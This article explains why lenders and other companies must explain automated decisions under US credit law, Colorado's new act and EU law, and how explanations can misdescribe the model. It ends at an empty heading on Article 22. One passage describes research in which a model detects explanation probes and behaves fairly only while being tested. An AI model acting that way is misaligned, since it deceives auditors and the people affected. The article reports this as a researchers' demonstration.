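# Legal liability and explainable AI: why companies explain automated decisions, and when the explanation does not match the system

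## Background: automated decisions and the explanations given for them

Explainable AI is a branch of computer science that develops methods for describing how a model arrived at its output. Much of the commercial demand for these methods comes from law. Lenders, employers and insurers use models to decide who gets a loan, a job or a policy, and in many places they must give the person reasons, or at least information. A company that gives no reasons, or false ones, can face a fine or a lawsuit. US credit law has required lenders to give reasons since the 1970s. According to *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023), this requirement has made lenders more cautious about complex models and may have created a market for software that produces compliant reasons. But a company can meet its legal duty with an explanation that misdescribes what the model did, and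 the person who receives it usually has no way to tell.

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer system makes wholly or mainly by itself. When a company refuses someone a loan this way, it has the model and the data and chooses how to word the explanation, while the applicant has only a letter. A regulator or a court can in principle demand more, but often becomes involved only after someone complains or sues. Even the company may not fully understand the model. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey by two British financial regulators in which half of the respondents said they only partly understood the AI they used, because other firms had supplied the models.

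### From a score to a refusal

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator of consumer lending, defines a credit score in its guide *What is a credit score?* as a prediction of how someone will behave with credit, such as how likely they are to repay on time. A company computes the score from the person's credit reports, using a formula called a scoring model. In the FICO score, which many US lenders use, payment history accounts for 35%, total debt for 30%, the length of the credit history for 15%, and new credit and the mix of credit types for 10% each, according to the CFPB's *Understanding credit scores*.

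A lender turns a risk score into a decision by setting a cutoff. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) includes a sample refusal letter that the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote for a loan applicant. The applicant's predicted risk was 70%, and the lender's limit for approval was 25%. According to the letter, the main reason for the refusal was the loan's length, which was 48 months, compared with an average of around 18 among approved applicants. The second reason was a low checking balance. The letter ends by advising the applicant to request a much shorter loan. The 70% score doesn't show which factors produced it, so the ranking of reasons must have come from another source. The letter also doesn't show whether an 18-month loan would have brought the risk below 25%.

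Ranking the inputs is easy with a simple scorecard, because each one adds or removes a fixed number of points whatever the others are. The lender can read off which inputs lowered the applicant's score most. In more complex models the inputs interact, so the effect of one depends on the value of another. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) give the example of extra debt that counts against an applicant on a low income and in favour of one who earns more. There is then no single answer to how much the debt mattered. They also imagine a model that rates people with two to four years in their job above people with five or more. A model with 100 inputs contains 4,950 pairs that might interact, not counting groups of three, while Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a psychological theory that people can understand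 only about seven rules.

### Ways of explaining a model

One solution is to use an interpretable model, which needs no separate explanation because it is simple enough for a person to follow its whole calculation. For example, a fairground ride might admit anyone over 1.4 metres, and anyone over 1.2 metres who comes with an adult. A lender might use a short decision tree or a points-based scorecard.

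Reading the whole model can also expose mistakes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) retells the case of an interpretable model of pneumonia deaths in which asthma lowered a patient's predicted risk. Doctors had treated asthmatic patients aggressively, so these patients died less often, and the model reproduced that pattern. Researchers could see the rule because they could read the model. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) reports the common view that choosing an interpretable model means giving up accuracy, and the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's reply that in many cases it does not.

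A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output, produced afterward by a separate method. It is like guessing the recipe for a restaurant's sauce by tasting it. The guess may be right, or it may give a similar taste from other ingredients. Phillips and colleagues note that software can often produce such an explanation without knowing how the model works inside, as long as it can feed the model inputs and see the outputs.

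Feature attribution is a post-hoc explanation that assigns each input a share of the influence on the output. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues take an example from insurance supervisors, in which a driver learns that driving history had a 40% impact on the premium, the type of vehicle 30% and location 20%. These shares add up to 90%, which leaves 10% unexplained.

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the decision to change. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a missed train, which you would have caught if you had reached the platform 15 minutes earlier. For a refused loan, the explanation might be that you would have got it with an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000. One refusal can have several true counterfactuals. Barocas and colleagues describe an applicant who could qualify either by earning $5,000 more or by staying six months longer in the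 same job. The lender should choose which to mention based on how soon the applicant needs the money and whether a better-paid job is available, but it probably knows neither.

Under US credit law, a lender that refuses credit or worsens its terms must send an adverse action notice stating the principal reasons, meaning the main factors behind the decision. Barocas and colleagues treat principal reasons as closer to a justification of the decision, and counterfactuals as advice about the next application. The two can conflict because a method that searches for the easiest thing to change may pass over a deciding factor that the applicant cannot change, such as race, the example that worries them most.

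### Lawful, faithful and useful

People can mean different things when they call an explanation good. An explanation is legally sufficient if it meets the duty that a given law imposes, and these duties vary widely. Illinois, for instance, requires employers that use AI to assess video interviews to explain beforehand how the AI works and what general types of characteristics it uses. An employer can do that without explaining why it rejected a particular applicant.

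A faithful explanation correctly describes how the system reached its output. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and judge it separately for each person's inputs. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) follows Jacovi and Goldberg in distinguishing faithfulness from plausibility. A plausible explanation seems reasonable to a human reader but may describe the model wrongly. Faithfulness is also separate from whether the decision was right. For example, a lender may correctly refuse someone who would have defaulted but give a false reason for the refusal.

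A useful explanation lets the person correct an error in their file, contest the decision, or find recourse (a change they can make that would turn the refusal into an approval). Darapaneni and colleagues, following Edwards and Veale, argue that an accurate attribution is not a meaningful explanation if the person cannot use it in any of these ways. They add that in India the person may be reading it in a second language on a basic phone.

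*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives a case from US public housing in which acting on a faithful explanation does not help the applicant. A family has assets above the $100,000 limit and also owns a home it could live in. Either fact alone makes it ineligible. The language model that wrote the explanation named the assets and cited the correct regulation but left out the home. If the family brings its assets under the limit and reapplies, it will be refused again. To see how often this could happen, Arunkumar V encoded the housing rules and ran all 2,304 combinations of ten simplified facts about an applicant. Of these, 2,292 were ineligible, 2,204 of them for two or more reasons. Fixing one reason would have been enough in essentially none of those 2,204. The count weights every combination equally, so it is not a rate among real applicants.

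A notice can also be lawful and faithful to the system but still unclear to the reader. Barocas and colleagues point out that the official interpretation of the US credit rules allows a lender to give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the period was too short. Most readers will guess that correctly. But if the reason is "length of employment" and the model lowers scores after five years in a job, they may well guess wrong. Conversely, a letter that wrongly gives a missed payment as the reason may help the reader, since catching up on payments tends to help with any lender.

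The reasons US lenders give in their notices must accurately describe the factors they actually considered, so an explanation that meets the legal standard is supposed to be faithful too. Shanklin and colleagues show that the rules prescribe no single method for selecting reasons, and that researchers have proposed several measures of faithfulness that can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. A lender can therefore follow and document a defensible procedure without settling whether its notices are faithful.

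### Where mismatches come from

Some mismatch between the explanation and the system is unavoidable because a notice has to be short. A full list of a model's inputs would overwhelm the reader, and in practice US lenders give no more than four reasons. The omitted inputs can matter to the applicant. Suppose, in a variation on a case from Barocas and colleagues, that an explanation mentions income but not length of employment. The applicant moves to a better-paid job, which resets her length of employment to zero, and the lender refuses her again.

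The choice of explanation method also changes which reasons a notice lists, even when each method works as intended. Shanklin and colleagues give a hypothetical application with four weaknesses. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points to the risk score, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 points on their own, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A method that splits the joint effect evenly gives the short history and the heavy credit use 2 points each, so a notice with room for two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting the credit-use figure alone would remove 4 points, more than correcting either listed item. If that figure was a reporting error, nothing in the notice would prompt the applicant to check it.

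Ranking factors by how much correcting each one alone would change the outcome does not solve the problem. If either of two weaknesses is enough to trigger the same penalty, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so this ranking gives no weight to either. Both methods describe the same model, and choosing between them requires deciding what the notice is for.

Explanations can also contain plain errors. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that post-hoc explanations may not match the model's actual decision, and that small changes in the data can produce drastically different explanations. A misleading explanation can also look plausible. They add that there is no universally accepted way to measure whether an explanation is correct or complete, so a company that looks for such errors may not find them.

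Finally, the company has an interest in how the explanation reads. Barocas and colleagues argue that choosing what to leave out gives the company a new kind of power over the applicant. For example, a lender could tell an applicant what to change to qualify for a loan at the interest rate that earns the lender the most, and the applicant might never learn that a different change would have led to a cheaper loan.

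Deception is also technically possible. Darapaneni and colleagues describe work by Slack and colleagues (2020), who showed that a model can detect when explanation software is probing it and produce fair decisions only then. This was a researchers' demonstration and is no evidence that any lender has done it. But it means a favourable explanation is weak evidence when the company providing it has a motive to arrange one.

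### From legal duty to possible check

Several steps separate a legal duty to explain a decision from the notice an applicant reads. Legislators, regulators and courts define the duty. The company chooses a model and a method for ranking the factors behind the model's output, then describes the top factors in words a customer can understand. The applicant receives this notice, and someone may or may not later compare it with the model. Errors and the choice of method distort the explanation when the company ranks the factors, and shortening distorts it when the company writes the notice. The company's own interest can affect any step it controls.

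*Five policy uses* borrows an account of accountability from Metcalf and colleagues (2021) with three components: an actor who provides information about a system, a forum that evaluates the information, and consequences that follow from the evaluation. A company that explains its own model, judges its own explanations and decides what to do about the faults controls all three, and nobody outside can force a change. The applicant has only the notice and cannot check it against the model without access to the model.

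## United States law: the duty to state specific reasons for a refusal

In the United States, the duty to explain a refusal of credit comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), the federal law against discrimination in lending. Congress added the duty in 1976. The details are in Regulation B, which implements the act, and in the CFPB's official commentary on the regulation. The act and the regulation cover business credit as well as personal credit, according to the commentary in BankersOnline's *Part 1002*.

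The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) gives two main purposes for the duty, which it takes from a Senate report and later court rulings. Lenders who know they will have to explain a refusal are less likely to discriminate, and applicants who know the reason can improve their credit, or correct the record if the lender relied on wrong information. A false reason defeats both purposes, because it can hide discrimination and lead the applicant to fix the wrong thing.

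A lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses the application, closes an existing account, worsens the account's terms or refuses to raise a credit limit, it must either give its reasons in the notice or tell the applicant how to request them.

Regulation B requires lenders to give the specific, principal reasons for a refusal. A lender can't just tell applicants that they fell short of its internal standards or didn't reach a qualifying score. The lender in Claude's sample letter, for instance, could not have given only the 70% risk figure and the 25% limit.

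### Where the rules demand accuracy

Section 1002.9(b)(2) of Regulation B deals with the reasons a lender gives for a refusal. The central requirement in the CFPB's commentary on it, *Comment for 1002.9*, is that the reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that used a scoring system may name only factors that the system scored, and it may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. The lender must name the real factor even if the applicant will not see what it has to do with repaying a loan, as in the CFPB's example of the age of the applicant's car.

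The reasons must also come from the stage at which the applicant failed. If software passes an application but a loan officer refuses it because the income looks unstable, the notice must give the officer's reason, even if the software also scored income. If the software neither approves nor refuses the application and the officer decides against it, the notice must include reasons from both. If a single fact, such as a bankruptcy, triggers an automatic refusal, the lender must name that fact.

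Regulation B includes sample forms with a checklist of common reasons. If a lender's real reason is not on the list, it must not tick the nearest item instead. The regulation gives the example of a lender that considers only references from banks (in a copy that CustomsMobile last checked in August 2026). That lender must write "insufficient bank references", because "insufficient credit references" would suggest that it had also considered references from other lenders.

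A second federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), separately requires a lender that used a credit score in a refusal to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent inquiries. Those factors explain the score, which may be only one part of the lender's decision, so the CFPB does not accept them as a substitute for the reasons that ECOA requires. It is also not enough for a lender to report that it obtained a credit report. If it refused the applicant because of overdue debts in that report, it must say so. The FCRA's notice duties also apply to employers, landlords and insurers who act on a consumer report.

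### Where the rules leave room

Regulation B does not set the number of reasons a lender must give. In its commentary, the CFPB says that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant, but this is only advice, and a lender with five principal reasons would have to give all five. In practice, a lender can stop at four by treating the fifth as minor, because the commentary does not define how much a factor must weigh to be principal. The FCRA is more definite about its key factors, which a company must list in order of their effect on the score.

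This gap matters more as models grow. If a model scores 1,000 inputs, a notice could name almost any of them and still name a factor "actually scored". The requirement that the reasons be the principal ones is harder to meet, and the commentary does not define "principal".

The lender also does not have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can give "length of residence," the reason mentioned earlier, without further explanation.

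For scoring systems, the commentary describes two acceptable ways of selecting the reasons. In both, the lender compares the applicant's score on each factor with an average and selects the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below it. The average can be that of applicants whose total score was at or just above the pass mark, or that of all applicants. The lender can use either, and the choice can change which reasons it selects.

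A lender may also use any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either listed method. The commentary gives no test of similarity and no guidance for cases where the two listed methods disagree. Both methods also assume that each factor has its own score, as on a scorecard. Where inputs interact, the lender must first decide how to divide their joint effect, and the commentary gives no guidance on this either. The example from Shanklin and colleagues showed that this decision can leave the most important correction off the notice. The rules seem to prohibit plainly false reasons but leave lenders considerable freedom in choosing which of several true factors to list.

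### Damages and defences

An applicant can sue over a defective notice. A lender that breaks any of the act's requirements owes the applicant compensation for actual losses (civil liability section, GovInfo). A court can add punitive damages of up to $10,000 for an individual. In a class action, total punitive damages cannot exceed $500,000 or 1% of the lender's net worth, whichever is less (FindLaw). When setting the amount, a court considers factors that include the actual damages and how often the lender broke the rules (Justia, *2018 US Code*).

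The cap on punitive damages in a class action reaches its maximum of $500,000 when a lender's net worth is $50 million, so it is low for a large lender. A lender that misstated its reasons to 100,000 people would owe them at most $5 each in punitive damages if they sued as a class. Actual damages have no cap, but applicants must prove that the wrong reason caused them a loss, which may be hard if the lender would have refused them anyway.

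Regulation B excuses a faulty notice if the fault was an inadvertent error, meaning a mechanical, electronic or clerical mistake that the lender did not intend and that happened despite reasonable procedures to prevent it. An error of legal judgment does not qualify. The lender must correct the notice as soon as possible after discovering the mistake. A software fault that prints the wrong reason code on a batch of letters could qualify. A selection method that regularly picks the wrong factors is less likely to qualify, because the lender chose the method and the software ran as intended.

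The other defence protects a lender from civil liability under the act if it follows the official commentary in good faith, according to the CFPB's *Supplement I*. This gives lenders a strong motive to use one of the two listed methods, or something close to them, even if another method would describe a complex model better. The defence probably does not protect a lender that knows its stated reasons are wrong, because the commentary also requires accuracy.

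### The circulars on complex models

The CFPB twice issued guidance on how these rules apply to AI. In the 2022 circular, it said that lenders may not use a model for credit decisions if the model is so complex that they cannot accurately identify the reasons for a refusal. The duty is the same whatever the technology, and a lender's failure to understand its own system is no defence.

In a footnote to its 2022 circular, the CFPB pointed out that post-hoc explanations only approximate the model. A lender that relies on them must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. This was the closest that federal credit guidance came to requiring a faithful explanation in the technical sense, but the CFPB did not describe a valid test or say how much error it would tolerate. JD Supra's *CFPB issues new circular on application of ECOA adverse action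 notice requirements* criticized the circular for containing nothing new about the law and no guidance to help lenders comply. That criticism is reasonable for the validation footnote, since lenders were expected to meet an unstated standard.

The CFPB's second circular, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), was more concrete. It addressed lenders that feed unusual data into their models and then pick a familiar phrase from the sample form. If a model refuses an applicant because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an acceptable reason, even if the lender believes the profession matters because of future income. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where they shop, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender would likely have to give details such as the type of shop or the goods.

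The shopping example has a precedent in a 2008 complaint, cited by the CFPB, in which the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the credit card company CompuCredit had reduced customers' credit lines partly because they used their cards at places such as pawn shops and night clubs. The CFPB also argued that it is more important for lenders to name the specific factors behind a decision because they do not have to explain how those factors counted.

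On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew both circulars, and its *Withdrawn Guidance* page still lists them. They were among 67 documents withdrawn, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). The group also included a circular on algorithmic scores in hiring and promotion.

The CFPB gave three reasons for the withdrawals in its Federal Register notice (2025). It now wanted to issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden of compliance. It was cutting its own enforcement to what statutes required, so it needed less guidance. And it thought companies had no strong claim to rely on non-binding documents. It did not argue that the two circulars had misread ECOA. It described the withdrawals as "not necessarily final", pending a review, but in the meantime it would not prioritise action against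 companies that departed from the withdrawn guidance.

The CFPB did not change the legal duty by withdrawing the 2023 circular, which included a statement that such circulars impose no legal requirements. The act, Regulation B and the official commentary all stayed in force, even after the 2026 rule in which the CFPB concluded that ECOA does not cover disparate impact (KPMG, *CFPB Final Rules*, 2026). A lender still breaks the regulation if it ticks the closest reason on a form instead of giving the actual one, and it still contradicts the commentary if it omits a principal reason.

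Lenders are no longer explicitly expected to validate post-hoc methods, and the commentary on reasons does not mention validation. A regulator or plaintiff can still argue that a lender cannot know its reasons are accurate without testing them, but they now have to base that argument on the general requirement of accuracy.

### What regulators found

Shortly before the withdrawal, the CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (January 2025) reported on examinations of car lenders that used AI scoring models, some with more than a thousand input variables. Examiners found that the lenders had not done enough to ensure that their notices complied with the law, including in how they selected the reasons when a refusal was based on the model's score. The lenders had also not validated that their selection process produced accurate results.

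The examiners told the lenders to test and validate their methods, and the account mentions no fine. The lenders changed their policies and sent in reports on their validation work, which the examiners were still reviewing at the time of publication.

These findings are good evidence that at least one lender was sending out reasons from a very large model without knowing whether they were right. They do not show how often the reasons were wrong, because the examiners reported a lack of testing, not test results. They also do not show how common the problem was, because the CFPB protects lenders' anonymity by writing about institutions in the plural even when a finding may concern only one.

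The clearest public case of allegedly inaccurate reasons is Massachusetts's settlement with the student lender Earnest Operations. Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million in the settlement, which the state's attorney general announced on 10 July 2025, according to DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025). Earnest denied the allegations and admitted no violation.

The Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, which records the settlement, describes how Earnest allegedly came to give applicants the wrong reasons. When employees refused an application by hand, they chose one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. The models used facts about the applicant's education, such as the type of degree, the rank of the school and the default rate of borrowers from that school. Various versions of the menu left out some of these facts. If the real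 reason was missing, the employee picked another one.

Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons automatically. When that model failed to produce a specific reason, an employee had to work out the reason for the refusal "without insight" into the scoring model's decision.

The menu problem can occur even when a model is easy to interpret. Earnest's first algorithm for refinancing student loans was a scorecard with variables and weights that people had selected, so the reasons for a low score were easy to identify. If the allegations are right, the company had this information, but its form had no place for it. A lender could use an interpretable model, or a perfect attribution method, and still send false reasons if the correct ones are lost or changed between the calculation and the letter.

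The settlement requires Earnest to have methods to ensure that it uses interpretable models for credit decisions, and to be able to validate each reason on every individual notice. This validation requirement is stricter than the one in the CFPB's withdrawn footnote, which covered lenders' explanation methods in general. Earnest must also keep records of its algorithmic decisions for four years, file annual compliance reports, and give the attorney general raw data on Massachusetts customers on request. These last duties let somebody outside the company compare the notices with the model.

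Earnest's $2.5 million settlement is five times the ECOA cap on punitive damages in a class action, but it is difficult to say how much of it was for the inaccurate notices. The settlement also covers allegations that Earnest's models disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants and that the company automatically refused applicants without at least a green card. Its terms bind only Earnest, and no court ruled on the facts.

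The case shows that enforcement can continue without the CFPB. The attorney general treated inaccurate reasons as a breach of ECOA and Regulation B, and therefore as an unfair and deceptive practice under Massachusetts consumer law. When the CFPB justified its retreat in the Federal Register, it noted that much of its enforcement overlapped with that of state and other federal regulators.

### New state duties in Colorado and California

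Colorado has created a new duty that extends well beyond credit. Governor Jared Polis signed the law on 14 May 2026, according to the National Law Review (2026). It replaces a broader 2024 AI act that never took effect, and it applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services, with exemptions for some sectors. It applies when an automated system's output is more than a trivial factor in the decision and affects the outcome, including when a person makes the final decision but relies on a score or ranking.

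A company that makes an adverse decision with such a system must send the person a plain-language description of the decision and the system's part in it within 30 days. It must also explain how to request more information, including the system's name, its developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used. The person can ask to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, to have a human reconsider the decision. The reviewer must have enough information to understand the main factors behind the output, so companies have a reason to obtain explanations for their own staff too.

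The act does not require the company to state the principal reasons for its decision. A rejected job applicant could learn that software ranked the applications, and which kinds of data it used, without learning why theirs ranked near the bottom. The attorney general's proposed rules of August 2026 would close much of this gap. According to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* (2026), companies would have to identify the principal reasons specifically and disclose any personal data, inferences, scores or missing information that led to the outcome. The Colorado Attorney General's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set a public hearing for 26 October, and the act requires final rules by 1 January 2027.

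Lenders can use their ECOA notice to comply with the Colorado act, but only if the notice meets the state's requirements. An ordinary ECOA notice probably does not, since it does not have to mention software or a right to human review. The lender would have to add a short statement about both. Companies can withhold trade secrets as long as they tell the person they have withheld something.

Enforcement looks weaker than under ECOA. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and the act creates no new right for individuals to sue. Until 2030, a company will usually have 60 days to fix a violation that the attorney general considers fixable, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year of this work, assuming it would need an additional 0.4 of a full-time employee. That seems unlikely to pay for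 testing many companies' explanations against their models.

California's separate regulations on automated decisions, issued under its consumer privacy law, let people request information from a business about the logic of the system and how the business used its output. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations* (2026) notes that Colorado's act covers several sets of data that California's regulations exempt, and predicts that Colorado's rules will therefore influence AI policy more generally.

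## European law: the right to learn how a decision was actually reached

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, lets people ask a company how it used their data to reach an automated decision. The right applies to jobs, insurance and phone contracts as well as loans. Unlike the US rules, the GDPR has no sample list of reasons and no rule for selecting them, so judges have had to work out what a company must tell someone who asks. The leading judgment is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), in which the Court of Justice of the EU considered a phone company's refusal to give a woman a €10-a-month contract.

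### Articles 15 and 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A recital (an introductory passage that helps interpret the law but is not binding by itself) gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without human involvement.

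A company may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. A lender can avoid Article 22 by having an employee decide, as long as the employee does more than approve the computer's answer.

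Article 15 gives people a general right of access to their own data. Under paragraph 1(h), a company that makes automated decisions of the kind covered by Article 22 must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the significance and likely consequences for the person. Articles 13 and 14 require companies to give similar information without being asked, around the time they obtain the data.

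Only the recital mentions a right to an explanation of the decision itself, so legal scholars disagreed about whether the binding articles contained one. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that the articles did not. In their view, a company had to describe in general terms how its system worked but did not have to explain why the system had decided a particular case as it did. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied the same year that information is meaningful only if it helps people to use their rights, such as the right to contest a decision. On that reading, the articles amount to a right to explanation even though they never use the phrase. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) credits this dispute with starting a broader discussion of algorithmic transparency.

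If Wachter and colleagues were right, a lender could write one description of its scoring system and send it to everyone who asked.

### When a credit score is itself a decision

The GDPR also seemed to have a gap where one company computes a score and another acts on it. A credit bureau could say that the lender had made the decision, and the lender could say that it did not know how the bureau had calculated the score it bought. The applicant might then get no explanation from either company.

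The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, closed most of this gap on 7 December 2023 in case C-634/21. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. When she asked SCHUFA about the score, it told her the number and outlined its method but kept the weights secret. The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The duty to explain therefore falls on the bureau, which has the model.

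The test excludes scores that a lender does not draw strongly on. In the German case, banks almost always refused the loan when the score was poor. The Court did not say how often a lender would have to depart from a score to fall outside the test. A Wiesbaden court's 2025 judgment and a new German law on scoring followed the Court's ruling.

### A refusal over ten euros a month

The phone company in the Austrian case relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit bureau. The customer, whom the Court calls CK, complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the bureau to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. The bureau went to court, arguing that it did not have to tell her more than it already had because of its trade secrets.

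The bureau had sent CK a score and told her that it had given "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data about her. In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that the bureau had neither explained the score properly nor given sufficient reasons for being unable to. The bureau sent her nothing more after the ruling, but the City Council of Vienna, which had to enforce the judgment, decided that the bureau had done enough. CK challenged that decision before the Vienna Administrative Court, which referred a series of questions to the Court of Justice.

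The Vienna court had noticed that the information the bureau sent to CK, including the score, showed very good credit standing, although the profile behind the refusal had rated her as unable to afford €10 a month. The explanation therefore seemed to describe a different calculation from the one that led to the refusal. The mismatch was unusually easy to see because the two results were opposites. If the bureau had sent her a mediocre score, the mismatch might have gone unnoticed.

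The Vienna court reasoned that CK's right of access would be worthless if the GDPR gave her no way to check what she was told, since any company could supply false information. It appointed an expert to say what the bureau should disclose. The expert's list included the personal data that went into each factor, the mathematical formula, the value CK received on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. It also included a list of scores that the bureau had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's. CK or someone helping her could have used this information to recalculate her score and check whether the bureau had applied the same formula to other people.

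### What the explanation must contain

The Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025, more than five years after CK had won in Austria. It held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and of the result it produced. Its main argument, which resembled Selbst and Powles's, was that people cannot contest a decision effectively if they do not understand the reasons for it. Some researchers doubt that explanations can support such a challenge.

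The Court also compared the GDPR's language versions. The Dutch text requires useful information and the Romanian text relevant information, while the English and German words can mean both intelligible and valuable. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so the information must be both clear and valuable.

The company must explain, concisely and in plain language, the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result. The person must be able to understand which of their data the company used. The Court of Justice of the EU added in its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), that they must also understand how the company used it. Under the US commentary, reasons must likewise describe the factors "actually considered or scored". In both systems, even a reasonable-sounding explanation breaks the law if it describes a different calculation.

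The complexity of a system does not excuse a company from explaining it. The CFPB took the same position in a 2022 circular that it later withdrew, whereas the European ruling binds national courts in similar cases.

The Court did not adopt the expert's list. A company cannot meet its duty merely by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the process in detail, because neither is concise or intelligible enough. This protects people from a company that overwhelms them with mathematics, but the formula was the part of the list that would have let CK check the bureau's account. Since the ruling only rejects a formula provided alone, it does not stop a court from ordering a company to provide one along with a readable explanation.

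For profiling like CK's, the Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation. Fresz and colleagues recount that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed counterfactuals in 2018 as a way to give people useful advice while keeping a model's workings secret. Wachter and Mittelstadt had denied that the GDPR contained a right to explanation, but their proposal offered an easy way to satisfy one.

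A counterfactual only partly meets the Court's standard. Suppose a bureau tells an applicant that she would have passed with £300 more in monthly income. This can be true without mentioning that the bureau used her address, her age and her sex. The Court requires that she understand which of her data the bureau used, so a bureau that gives a single counterfactual should probably list the data as well. The Court left it to the Vienna court to decide whether a counterfactual is enough, saying that it "could" find the approach sufficient.

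According to the Court, if the bureau had simply not given CK the profile it had produced for the phone company, she could obtain it through her ordinary right of access, because a profile that a company generates about someone is also personal data. The bureau also had to explain why that profile conflicted with the score it had sent her, and how it had reached the result behind the refusal. Explaining only how it had calculated the score it sent her would not be enough.

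The Vienna court had also asked whether the information must be detailed enough for the person to determine whether the decision was really based on it. The Court answered this together with other questions and did not expressly grant such a right. It noted that people can check their personal data for errors under another part of Article 15. An applicant can use that right to find a wrong address or an invented debt, but not to learn whether the bureau weighted the address as it claimed. European law therefore requires a faithful explanation but does not give the recipient a reliable way to check that it is faithful.

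### Trade secrets go to a judge or regulator

An Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would endanger a company's trade secrets. The Court of Justice of the EU ruled that the GDPR forbids such a rule, because the person's interest in access and the company's interest in secrecy must be weighed in each case, and a national legislature cannot fix the result in advance.

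A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data must now give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much of it the person may see. The person should still learn something. The authority's staff have a duty of secrecy, so a company can comply without showing its formula to competitors. Colorado, by contrast, only requires a company to say that it is withholding information.

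The European procedure lets an authority or court compare a company's explanation with the calculation, but it is a limited check. The authority or court receives the information in order to decide what to disclose, and it may not have the staff to test a large model. The procedure also starts only when the company claims that something is protected, so a company that sends a simple but false explanation need not trigger it. Data protection authorities can separately demand any information their work requires, but they would first need a reason to look.

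### New rights for borrowers and under the AI Act

Borrowers have had a more specific right since 20 November 2026, when the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive began to apply through national laws. It covers most consumer loans up to €100,000 but not mortgages. If a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess whether someone can repay, Article 18(8) gives the borrower the right to a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment on request, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. The borrower can also give their view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision.

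The word "involves" makes this right broader than the GDPR's. A lender whose employees make the final decision can argue that Article 22 does not apply, but it must still explain an assessment that involved automated processing. When a lender refuses an application, the directive also requires it to say, where relevant, that it used automated processing, so the borrower knows to ask about it. The directive does not prescribe a method of explanation or a test of accuracy.

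Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, creates another right to explanation. It applies when a company or public body bases a decision on the output of certain "high-risk" systems, and the decision significantly affects someone who thinks it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III of the act lists these systems, which include those for credit scoring, recruitment, and pricing life and health insurance. The person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the main elements of the decision and the system's role in making it. As under the directive, the right applies even if a human made the final choice.

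Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already give the same right. The GDPR usually gives that right when a loan refusal is fully automated. Article 86 is likely to matter more when a recruiter rejects an applicant after reading a ranking produced by software.

The right in Article 86 will probably apply from 2 December 2027. It covers only Annex III systems, and the EU has postponed the rules for those systems from 2 August 2026 to that date, according to NautaDutilh's *The Digital Omnibus*. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the postponement took effect in July 2026. A claimant could argue that the delay does not apply to Article 86, because the article is in a different chapter of the act from the main duties for high-risk systems.

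### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

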